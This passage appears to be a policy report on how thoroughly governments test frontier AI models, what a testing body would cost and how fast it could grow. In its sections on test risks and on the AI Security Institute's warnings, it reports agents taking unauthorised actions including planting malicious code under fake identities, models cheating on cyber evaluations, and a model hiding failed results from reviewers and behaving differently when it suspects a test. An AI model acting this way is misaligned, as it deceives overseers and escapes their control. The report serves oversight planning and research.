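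A finding like that can't lead to a safer release, because users already have the weights and can remove the model's safeguards. It can still help banks, power companies and others who may face attacks from people using the model. Earlier tests of closed models help in the same way. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months before them, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Governments that test frontier closed models therefore get a few months' notice of what open models will be able to do, but that notice is getting shorter.

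### How thorough the tests are

Coverage counts every test equally, even though the time available varies a great deal. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May 2026 draft of the American executive order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some people in the industry wanted 14. The final order allows up to 30, so a developer could take part and give much less. The previews of GPT-5.6, which lasted about a month, are the best public example of access on that scale, though some of that access consisted of meetings.

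NIST reports that developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, because safeguards can hide what a model can do. When CAISI compared Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with GLM-5.2, it ran those three without their developers' external filters but did not remove the refusals trained into the models. The scores could therefore understate what the three models can do for someone who gets past the refusals.

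Limits on computing power have a similar effect. In the same assessment, CAISI stopped each model after 300 messages on an ExploitBench task and after a fixed amount of text on the other long tasks. AISI has found that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears and which tasks it can solve. A careful test of one model can cost far more than a quick test of several, so a body with a fixed budget could cover more models by testing each less thoroughly.

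The deepest access on record extends well beyond the finished model. By September 2025, Ticong reports, Anthropic had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations it never released and internal security information. The researchers also looked for ways around early safeguards. Testing this early lets them find weaknesses while the developer can still fix them easily.

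Deeper tests carry risks. During AISI's cyber tests in summer 2026, agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards to make the tests resemble a real attack. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project, using fake identities to win over the person in charge, who rejected the code. AISI then paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A model that arrived during the pause could have been counted as tested because it went through AISI's other tests, even if it was never tested for the most serious hacking abilities.

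Even a completed test can mislead testers who accept the score without checking how the model got it, because the model may have found a shortcut instead of using the skill being tested. In July 2026 AISI reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Whether a result has ever delayed a release

There is no public case of a government delaying a release because of a specific test result. The closest is GPT-5.6, which the White House asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit at first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a launch in advance. About 20 companies got the model on 26 June, and OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July, 13 days later.

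Testing played some part in those 13 days. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared the launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives. But the original request cited general security concerns, and officials were still building a framework for tests at the time. The White House also denies that it cleared the launch, with an official saying in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that companies alone decide when to release a model and that "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI still waited, so the government's request had an effect whether or not it was binding.

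The government intervened more forcefully over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but only after their release. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using them, which effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw both from the market. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story, reports that access returned after weeks of negotiation. The stated reason for the ban was "national security concerns", and no test result was made public. A classified result may have prompted the ban, in which case testing had far more influence than outsiders can see.

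Government tests have had a clearer effect on safeguards than on release dates. Beaumont reports that AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks uncovered dozens of weaknesses, including new "universal jailbreaks", which get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. Anthropic changed its defences in response to findings from government testers. A developer that fixes a problem before launch may have no reason to postpone, so the lack of delays doesn't prove that testing is useless. It is still unclear what would happen if a government found a problem that the developer couldn't fix in time.

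### Models that companies do not release

Governments can test every released model and still miss the most capable ones, which matter most. Suppose a company releases four models, each after a government test, and keeps two stronger ones for its own staff. Coverage is then 4 out of 4 for released models but only 4 out of 6 for all the models in use.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described internal models that were far more powerful than anything the two companies had released and difficult or even impossible to control in tests. It reports that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, their most capable models would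 drop out of both the numerator and the denominator, so the share of released frontier models that governments had tested would not fall.

Models can be dangerous before release, as when unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face hack. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of its models, because "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Slower releases would leave more time for outside tests, but staff could also use a powerful model for longer before anyone outside sees it.

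Governments do see some of these models. CAISI's 40 evaluations included leading models that were unreleased in May 2026, although NIST did not identify them and they may just have been awaiting launch. In July, AISI published early findings from attacks on the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally. The attacks test whether a company can catch a misbehaving model, and they can be useful even if AISI never gets access to the model.

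A better denominator would include every model above some capability level from the day a company's staff begin to use it. The American order's 30 days would not cover a purely internal model, because its developer never hands it to trusted partners. Outsiders also have no list of internal models, so governments can calculate coverage only for released models until companies disclose when they start using a new model and how capable it is.

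## Estimating what oversight of transformative AI would require

To test every frontier model before release, a government would need roughly 120 to 420 people and $60 million to $220 million a year. If it also supervised the models that developers keep for their own staff, it would need perhaps 320 to 1,200 people and $140 million to $560 million a year in total. The ranges are wide because they depend on guesses about how many models there will be and how intensively each must be tested. Analysts can build such an estimate by listing a body's tasks and pricing each one, or by looking at how many people older safety regulators employ per firm or product. The two methods have different faults, so it helps to use both.

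### Pricing the tasks one by one

In 2026, IFP estimated the cost of CAISI's work. It talked to people at evaluation organisations, then estimated the staff needed for each task that the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary had assigned to the centre. By its estimate, a "limited" CAISI that could do the core of the work would cost $26 million a year, and an "equipped" one that could do all of it would cost $84 million.

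The largest item in the equipped version is $24.6 million for developing tests and standards. At IFP's all-in cost of about $350,000 per technical employee, that pays for 70 people. They would build tests for weapons knowledge, hidden backdoors and resistance to attack. IFP assigns few of them to testing general ability, which companies already measure well, and expects other agencies to help with the chemical, biological and nuclear tests.

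Another $13.7 million pays for about 39 people to run the tests and monitor the field. They would test American and foreign models, both open and closed. They would also try different software set-ups around a model to find which one gets the best performance from it, then read through hundreds of pages of its working to check whether it really solved the problem. A further $10.2 million pays for 29 people to share findings, shape international standards and deal with industry. The last $3.5 million pays for about ten people to bring outside expertise into government, for example through hackathons and joint projects with the defence research agency DARPA.

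These four items add up to $52 million. Adding support staff, overheads, contracts and computing power at IFP's usual ratios raises that to between $74 million and $79 million. The rest of the full $84 million presumably pays for leadership and other staff outside the four items. Only about $5.7 million of the total would go on computing. The equipped centre would have around 185 people and the limited one around 57.

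Some of the assumptions look optimistic. IFP uses one salary for everybody, which it says overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. It also expects a finished test to last many years before it needs a major update, freeing its builders for other work. That seems unlikely for hacking tests, because models are improving at hacking within months, and a test that every new model passes no longer measures anything. If a test lasts only a year or two, the 70 builders will never be free to move on.

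The estimate's main limitation is that IFP costed only the tasks CAISI already has, which mostly consist of keeping policymakers informed about AI. IFP did not include inspectors inside companies, investigators, or lawyers to enforce an order, and it assumed that developers will keep handing over their models voluntarily. This is reasonable for a budget proposal to Congress, but it makes $84 million closer to a minimum than to the full cost of overseeing AI that automates most research.

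### Comparing AI with aircraft, reactors, drugs and banks

Older regulators do have inspectors and lawyers, and their size gives some idea of what a mature system costs. The table covers four American regulators: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the drug centre of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the safety branch of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which examines national banks. The figures are rounded and date from about 2024, before the federal staff cuts of 2025, so they are useful only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

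| Regulator | Staff | Yearly budget | What it supervises | Per firm or product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NRC | 2,800 | $950m | 94 power reactors | 30 staff, $10m |
| FDA drug centre | 6,000 | over $2bn | 50 new drugs approved in 2024 | 120 staff, over $40m |
| FAA safety branch | 7,500 | $1.7bn | about 7,000 airlines, charter operators and repair stations | 1 employee, $0.25m |
| OCC | 3,500 | $1.2bn | about 1,000 banks | 3 or 4 staff, $1.2m |

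These ratios can support either a large or a small estimate for AI, depending on which industry is used for comparison. For ten frontier developers, the aviation ratio implies about 10 regulators, the bank ratio 35 and the reactor ratio 300. For 20 new models a year, the drug ratio implies 2,400.

Much of this spread comes from the denominators. The FDA's drug centre also checks generic medicines and drugs already on sale, so 120 people per new drug is far too high. The NRC's staff also deal with waste and with radioactive material in hospitals. The FAA and OCC averages are too low for large companies, because they include repair shops and small-town banks. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, nearly 20 times its average per bank. That figure is a better guide to supervising a company like OpenAI or Google. But a large staff doesn't guarantee effective oversight,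 since the examiners missed the danger of trades that lost JPMorgan about $6 billion that year.

The comparison also depends on who does the testing. Drug companies run and pay for their own clinical trials, and the FDA reviews the results. If AI developers had to produce safety evidence to a set standard, a government could employ fewer testers, though it would still need enough experts to recognize bad evidence. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, a few dozen FAA officials oversaw about 1,500 such employees, and the aircraft entered service with a flaw that contributed to two fatal crashes.

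The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes moving some of the cost to industry without letting companies choose their examiners. Developers who opted in would pay fees, and a federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies. The government would then need to supervise the auditors, which takes fewer people than testing the models itself. The federation justifies the plan by arguing that AI safety claims rest "entirely" on tests by companies or by vendors they select. That is an overstatement, since AISI and CAISI already test some models, but a developer can usually decide who tests its models.

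The biggest difference is that the older regulators check products against established standards. An NRC inspector can spend years getting to know a plant whose design hardly changes, and knows what a safe pressure reading looks like. AI has no equivalent standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would give several agencies six months to write a common hazard scale for AI, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the safety levels for biology laboratories. The agencies could probably agree on categories in that time, but working out which safeguards are sufficient at each level is a research problem that extra inspectors won't solve.

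The useful figures for AI from this comparison are the NRC's 30 staff per reactor and the OCC's 65 examiners at one very large bank. Both agencies closely supervise complicated operations that could do great damage on any day, and a company running powerful models internally is similar.

### What a thorough test costs

Neither method deals properly with elicitation, which has become a large part of the cost of testing. Researchers usually cap the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) that can be used on a task. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported how scores changed when AISI raised this cap step by step, letting models work for longer on tests of hacking, software engineering, mathematics, academic knowledge and healthcare.

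AISI measures hacking ability by a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. A government that tested them only at the lower cap would have underestimated this horizon by a factor of about seven.

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that a task a person finishes in a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. A low cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the failure looks like a lack of ability. No model could complete a simulated 20-hour attack on a corporate network until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on earlier work with the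 security company Irregular, had already suggested the same effect. On a healthcare test, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably because models gain most from extra tokens when they can check their own work, as they can by running code.

A worked example shows what this does to a budget. Suppose a set of 100 tasks, ten attempts at each, and a price of $2 per million tokens, all invented for the purpose:

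- at 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the set costs $5,000
- at 50 million, it costs $100,000
- at 1 billion, which one recent model used while rebuilding a large program, it costs $2 million

A tester with four such sets, covering different dangers, would pay $400,000 per model at the middle setting. IFP's $5.7 million for computing would cover about 14 models a year at that setting, but none at the highest, which costs $8 million per model. Testers can save money by giving the largest budgets only to the hardest tasks. AISI has also released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. Some developers may let a government use their models for free, which would remove most of the cost but make the depth of testing depend on how much use they allow.

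### Three levels of oversight

Oversight can range from reading the news carefully to having inspectors on site, so its requirements have to be estimated separately for each level.

At the lowest level, awareness, the government knows roughly what the best models can do and can brief ministers before a crisis. It tests the most important models, often after release. IFP's limited version of CAISI, with 57 people and $26 million, fits this level fairly well. The upper estimate assumes about 40 more people to test general abilities and follow foreign AI, which the limited version barely covers. At IFP's rates, the total is about 100 people and $45 million.

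Independent testing of every frontier model requires a body that can keep up with releases. The number of people who run the tests is

testers = models per year × people per model × weeks per model ÷ 44 working weeks.

AISI tested an average of about 15 models a year up to the end of 2025. If each model took 12 people six weeks, the body would need about 25 testers. At 40 models a year, with each taking 20 people ten weeks, it would need about 180. It would also need 70 to 140 people to build the tests, where the lower figure is IFP's and the upper is double that, and 15 to 40 engineers for security and the testing platform. With support staff at IFP's ratios, the total is about 120 to 420.

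Salaries, overheads and contracts at IFP's rates come to roughly $51 million for the smaller body and $178 million for the larger. Computing adds $6 million in the low case, which assumes 15 models at $400,000 each. It adds $46 million in the high case, which assumes 40 models and gives a tenth of the tasks 1 billion tokens per attempt. The cost of IFP's equipped CAISI falls in the lower half of the resulting range, which is some reassurance that the assumptions are not absurd.

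Continuous supervision means officials follow a developer's work from training onwards, including models it never releases. This level adds a team for each developer to the testing body. Teams of 30 to 65 people, modelled on those of the reactor and bank examiners, would require 150 to 650 people in total for five to ten developers. Another 50 to 150 would handle investigations, legal work and administration.

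| Level | Staff | Money per year | Minimum access and authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awareness | 57–100 | $26m–$45m | public access to models, and reports of serious incidents |
| Testing every frontier model | 120–420 | $60m–$220m | a right to each model before release, with safeguards removed |
| Continuous supervision | 320–1,200 | $140m–$560m | a right to inspect internal models and to halt their use |

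These figures leave out new buildings and secure data centres, and they are for one government working alone. Two governments that trusted each other's results could share much of the testing. The staffing of the developer teams is the weakest assumption, since it is based on industries where the examiners know what to look for. Even the highest estimate is less than half the size of the NRC.

More funding alone does not raise a body's position in the table. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the British framework for AI safety, several of which correspond to the last column. Britain has no law that gives the government access to models or makes companies report incidents. It also has insufficient controls on the internal use of models and no power to halt deployment. The committee noted that voluntary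 cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the government's safety assessment differs from the company's. Even if AISI tripled in size, it could only argue with the company in that situation.

### Why the requirement keeps rising

The table shows the cost of overseeing models like those of 2026. Testing a model properly will cost more as models manage longer tasks. AISI estimated that, with a low cap of 2.5 million tokens, the time horizon on its hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost a sixfold increase in a year. At that rate, the relationship AISI found between task length and tokens implies that the tokens needed for the hardest tasks would grow by a factor of about 3.5 to 6 a year. If the price per token halved over the same year, the bill would still grow by 70% to 190%.

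The pace may be higher than that. AISI found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million tokens. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute told the prime minister in late November 2026 that the doubling time had fallen from eight months to under five by February, and that the strongest models since then were improving even faster. A sharper fall in token prices could cancel out the extra cost to testers. But cheaper tokens also let attackers afford longer attempts, so tests need larger token budgets to remain realistic.

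Both new releases and changes to models already on the market add to the work. In October 2024, AISI said that a model needs testing again when its developer adds a tool such as web search or allows customers to retrain it, or when outsiders discover a new way to draw out its abilities. A popular model might meet one of these conditions several times a year. The high case's count of 40 models allows for some repeat tests, but probably not all.

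Testing dangerous abilities also requires facilities that can contain them. AISI's *Incident Report* says that when models took unauthorised actions during the institute's hacking tests in July 2026, the security team contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it, but repairing the set-up took about two months. Several teams, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, added tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests, AISI reported. AISI has not published the cost, but live monitoring is a permanent expense, and the staff who rebuilt the system could not spend that time on tests. IFP's estimate has no separate line for this kind of security.

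AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks that now emerge during a model's development, before anyone plans a launch. A body that is fully staffed for testing at release may therefore be staffed for the wrong level of oversight. Moving from the second row of the table to the third more than doubles the requirement in both the low and high cases, even if the number of models stays the same.

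### What money cannot buy at once

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026 (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They told him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also wrote that nobody yet knows how to make sure that a model always does what its developers want, in a passage that Faisal (2026) quotes in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*.

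The directors worry that AI companies are handing AI development over to AI while the means of monitoring it get weaker. They cited Anthropic's report that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. Both figures are the companies' own, and "led" could cover many degrees of human involvement. Still, the figures suggest that a supervisor inside an AI company would increasingly have to check work that no employee had done or fully read.

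Tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave the directors a more direct reason for concern. AISI found that the model hid failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought (the notes a model writes while working through a problem). Faisal reports that the model suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs, so its good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

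AISI would benefit if the government took these warnings seriously, and the directors called themselves "highly uncertain" that AI will outpace the ability to control it. But if the claim that no method exists were false, a developer could easily refute it by publishing one. The lack of a method also limits what the extra staff in the staffing ranges could achieve. A hundred more testers could find more of the ways a model misbehaves, and find them sooner, but they couldn't certify that it will stay under human control, because no one yet knows what evidence would justify that. More money can fund the research, which may take years or fail. Until it succeeds, a government that insists on this assurance would have to keep the model out of use, which requires legal authority more than staff.

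## Estimating how much time governments have

Governments may have one year, three years or more than ten before transformative AI arrives, depending on the forecast. If an American agency decided in January 2027 to add testers, the new staff would finish their first useful evaluation about two years later under normal budget and hiring procedures, or perhaps six months later under emergency procedures.

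### What the forecasters are forecasting

The shortest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Sentinel, another forecasting group, has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

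The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records).

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
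| Sentinel, November 2026 | superhuman AI | about 2028 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | artificial general intelligence (AGI) | median 2047 |
| AI experts, April–May 2026 | AGI | median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |

Part of the 20-year gap arises because the forecasts are for different milestones. The AI Futures Project's first milestone concerns one occupation, whereas the panel's AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half the panel must also agree that such a system exists. A company could automate its own research years before these conditions were met.

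The panel's medians also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the expert median moves to the 62.5% point of the conditional distribution (0.5 ÷ 0.8), or around 2057. This date is approximate because it combines medians from different questions.

The 2050 figure leaves out another answer from the same experts, which is closer to this report's definition of transformative AI. On average, they give a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact will be comparable to that of agriculture or the rise of humans, the two levels above electricity on the survey's scale.

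The automation of AI research is probably the more useful deadline for a testing body, because the models it has to test could improve much faster after that.

None of these dates is stable. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median for an "automated coder", a lesser milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little in August, but three months later the group sharply shortened its forecasts. FutureSearch, which tracks several forecasters, found that two of the group's members had pushed their dates back during 2025 before bringing them forward again. It also says that the AGI definitions it compares only roughly match.

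AI nearly reached one of the expert panel's near-term forecasts before the survey closed. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos on 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left.

### Is progress speeding up?

The AI Futures Project's November revision rests mainly on an investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimate from these figures that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of that much acceleration by November was less than 4%.

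They then used several methods to project when AI would replace the best researchers. A straight-line projection of AI's judgement in choosing experiments gives July or September 2027. Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work give mid-2028, and a fuller model adjusted to match the 1.7 figure gives February 2027. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods use data from the same company.

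Outsiders also can't check the most important data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the estimate but notes that public models alone could be read as showing steady progress with one jump at Mythos. The acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's internal models are included.

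OpenAI has published different evidence, the pretraining loss of 13 models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training, so lower is better. In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

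That doesn't mean AI is becoming useful seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all the improvement between them came from later training, which the measure leaves out. OpenAI's test set is also small.

The sudden drop may also have a less dramatic explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied the accumulated research all at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, the new rate may not last. METR has since suggested another reason why loss broke its trend when two broader capability indexes did not: models may differ in how well they use additional output. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open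 AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of it. But in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was describing AI that helps scientists build its successors. Such help could matter a great deal without yet speeding up the whole process, but the two statements are still hard to reconcile.

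Earlier public data support some acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in three of four measures and none in the fourth. Models trained to reason step by step improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so progress has very probably sped up in the skills that matter most for AI research. It is much less certain whether AI itself is now the main cause and whether the pace will hold.

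### Three planning windows

Measured from January 2027, the forecasts suggest three windows:

- **One year, to January 2028.** AI replaces the best AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects.
- **Three years, to January 2030.** Research automation comes a year or two later than that, or it comes on time and its wider effects take a couple of years.
- **Ten years or more, from January 2037.** Progress meets serious obstacles, or AI remains unable to do many kinds of work, as the panel's AGI dates imply.

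Three years is the best main assumption for a government. The one-year forecast depends heavily on redacted evidence from a single company, while the panel answered before much of 2026's progress. A government still can't safely ignore the one-year window, because a body that is ready too late may be useless, which is worse than wasting some money by preparing too early. A deliberate slowdown by developers would lengthen all three windows.

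### Getting the money

American agencies begin planning their budgets well over a year before the fiscal year starts in October, and the president is supposed to send Congress a request by the first Monday in February. A decision in January 2027 would come very late for the fiscal 2028 request. If it missed that request, the next regular one would be for fiscal 2029, which starts in October 2028.

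Congress then usually passes its regular spending bills late, and has finished all of them on time for only four fiscal years since 1977. The Commerce Department's full-year funding became law on 9 March 2024, 15 March 2025 and 23 January 2026, on average nearly five months after the fiscal year began on 1 October.

In the meantime, agencies operate on stopgap funding, which generally holds them to the previous year's spending rate and prevents them from starting new projects. The current stopgap expires on 11 December 2026. If Congress replaces it with a full-year budget that includes the increase requested for CAISI, hiring could begin early in 2027. Another stopgap would probably delay hiring.

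Emergency money can move much faster. In 2020 the White House asked Congress for coronavirus funding on 24 February, and the president signed the first package 11 days later, on 6 March. A department can also move existing money between programmes, normally after notifying the appropriations committees, but this leaves another programme with less.

A British government with a majority in the Commons can be much more confident of passing its budget. The financial year begins in April, so a spending increase announced in an autumn Budget can reach a department about five months later. AISI's extra £120 million probably follows that pattern. A further award would most naturally come from the 2027 spending review, with the money available from April 2028, though the Treasury can release emergency funds sooner.

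### Hiring, clearance and training

The US Office of Personnel Management put the average time to hire across the federal government at about 101 days in fiscal 2023, against a target of 80. The count starts when a manager's request to fill the post is approved and ends on the employee's first day, and it excludes the wait for funding. Hiring AI evaluators may take longer than average because the skills are scarce and government pay is low. Direct-hire authority shortens the process by letting an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants.

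Top-secret clearances took roughly eight months on average in 2024 and 2025, and secret clearances took between four and five. CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified, so a new tester can start useful work while waiting, but needs at least an interim clearance for classified cyber testing. Britain's vetting service has aimed to complete its standard security check in about 25 working days and its highest-level check in about 95.

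No official figure exists for how long a new evaluator takes to become useful. For someone who already knows machine learning, it is reasonable to assume three months of training, then the six to ten weeks allowed above for testing one model. As a rough check, AISI had more than 30 technical staff about 13 months after the government announced the first funding for its predecessor.

### From a decision in January 2027 to a working team

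Suppose the US government decides in mid-January 2027 to add 20 evaluators to CAISI. The normal column assumes that the decision comes just in time to be included in the fiscal 2028 budget request and that Congress approves the funding five months late. The emergency column assumes quick funding, direct hiring and six weeks of training alongside experienced staff. Both columns assume that all the recruits start at the same time, which is optimistic.

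| Step | Normal procedure | Emergency procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget request | February 2027 | January 2027 |
| Money available | early March 2028 | mid-February 2027 |
| Jobs advertised | early April 2028 | mid-February 2027 |
| Staff start work | mid-July 2028 | mid-April 2027 |
| Training finished | mid-October 2028 | end of May 2027 |
| First useful evaluation | late December 2028 | mid-July 2027 |

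The normal route takes about 23 months, and more than half of that passes before any money arrives. Halving the time to hire would save only seven weeks. If the decision came too late for the fiscal 2028 request, the first evaluation would slip to December 2029.

Work that needs a top-secret clearance takes longer. Under normal procedures, new staff would get their clearances around March 2029, and the first classified evaluation would follow in late May, 28 months after the decision. In an emergency, interim clearances might allow a classified evaluation by late July 2027. Without interim clearances, the new staff would wait until about December for clearance and finish the evaluation in early 2028, just after the one-year window closes.

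Only the emergency route therefore fits the one-year window, and it leaves about six months for useful work. The normal route fits the three-year window with about a year to spare, but missing one budget request would use up nearly all of that year. With ten years or more, a government could miss several budget rounds and still build the team. In the earlier inequality, the lead time L is about half a year in an emergency and two to three years otherwise, not counting any further growth.

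AISI is in a better position because its next funding increase is already announced. If the money arrives in April 2027, the institute advertises posts in early March, and hiring and training take as long as in the normal American case, the new staff would finish their first evaluation in late November, about ten months after a January decision. Staff whose posts depend on a new award from April 2028 would finish theirs about a year later.

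These calendars cover only people and money. New legal powers can take far longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could enforce its rules for general-purpose models only from August 2026. A government that started a similar process in January 2027 would have its powers in about May 2032, more than two years after the three-year window closes.

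## Projecting current growth against the requirement

CAISI's appropriation was the same in fiscal 2026 as in fiscal 2024, and at that rate it will never reach the budget it needs. If Congress doubled the appropriation every year, CAISI would take about three years to reach IFP's $84 million, plus roughly two years before the first new money produced a finished test. AISI is much closer. It has enough staff for the lowest level of oversight, and by late 2027 it could have enough to test every frontier model, but only if the low estimate of the staff needed is right.

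### The formula for steady growth

A body that doubles at regular intervals has, after t years, a capacity of

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/d),

where C₀ is its capacity now and d is its doubling time in years. Setting C(t) equal to the requirement R gives log₂(R/C₀) doublings, or the d × log₂(R/C₀) years of growth in the earlier inequality.

The American budget of $15 million would have to double about 2.5 times to reach $84 million. Without the expired loan, the budget is $10 million and would have to double about 3.1 times. A body whose budget doubles every year would therefore need about 2.5 or 3.1 years. One whose budget doubles every two years would need twice as long, and one with a flat budget would never reach $84 million.

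AISI has about 100 technical staff and would need between 120 and 420 people to test every frontier model. Its technical staff has doubled about every 15 months, so at that pace the 0.3 to 2.1 doublings it needs would take 4 to 31 months. Treating the 100 as AISI's whole staff slightly overstates the growth it needs.

AISI's budget has grown more slowly than its staff. A plan from its parent department, DSIT (2025), gives it £66 million for 2025–26 and then 9% less, £60 million a year, until 2029–30, "to maintain current operations". The £66 million that AISI advertises is last year's figure. If the £120 million that HM Treasury added in October 2026 covers three years from April 2027, the budget would rise to £100 million a year, not the £106 million that the older figure implies. AISI and its predecessor had about £50 million a year in 2023–25, so the budget would have doubled in about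 three and a half years.

### Results for the three planning windows

The table below counts from January 2027 and adds a lead time to the years of growth. The lead time is two years for CAISI under normal procedures and ten months for AISI, because AISI's next increase is already funded. The yearly doubling for CAISI is hypothetical. "Low" means that the body meets the requirement in time only if the low estimate of the requirement is right.

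| Body and doubling time | Level of oversight | Doublings | Years needed | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI budget, flat (actual) | any | 1.4–5.8 | never | no | no | no |
| CAISI budget, 1 year | awareness | 1.4–2.2 | 3.4–4.2 | no | no | yes |
| CAISI budget, 1 year | testing every model | 2.6–4.5 | 4.6–6.5 | no | no | yes |
| CAISI budget, 1 year | continuous supervision | 3.8–5.8 | 5.8–7.8 | no | no | yes |
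| AISI staff, any | awareness | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| AISI staff, 15 months | testing every model | 0.3–2.1 | 1.2–3.4 | no | low | yes |
| AISI staff, 15 months | continuous supervision | 1.7–3.6 | 2.9–5.3 | no | low | yes |
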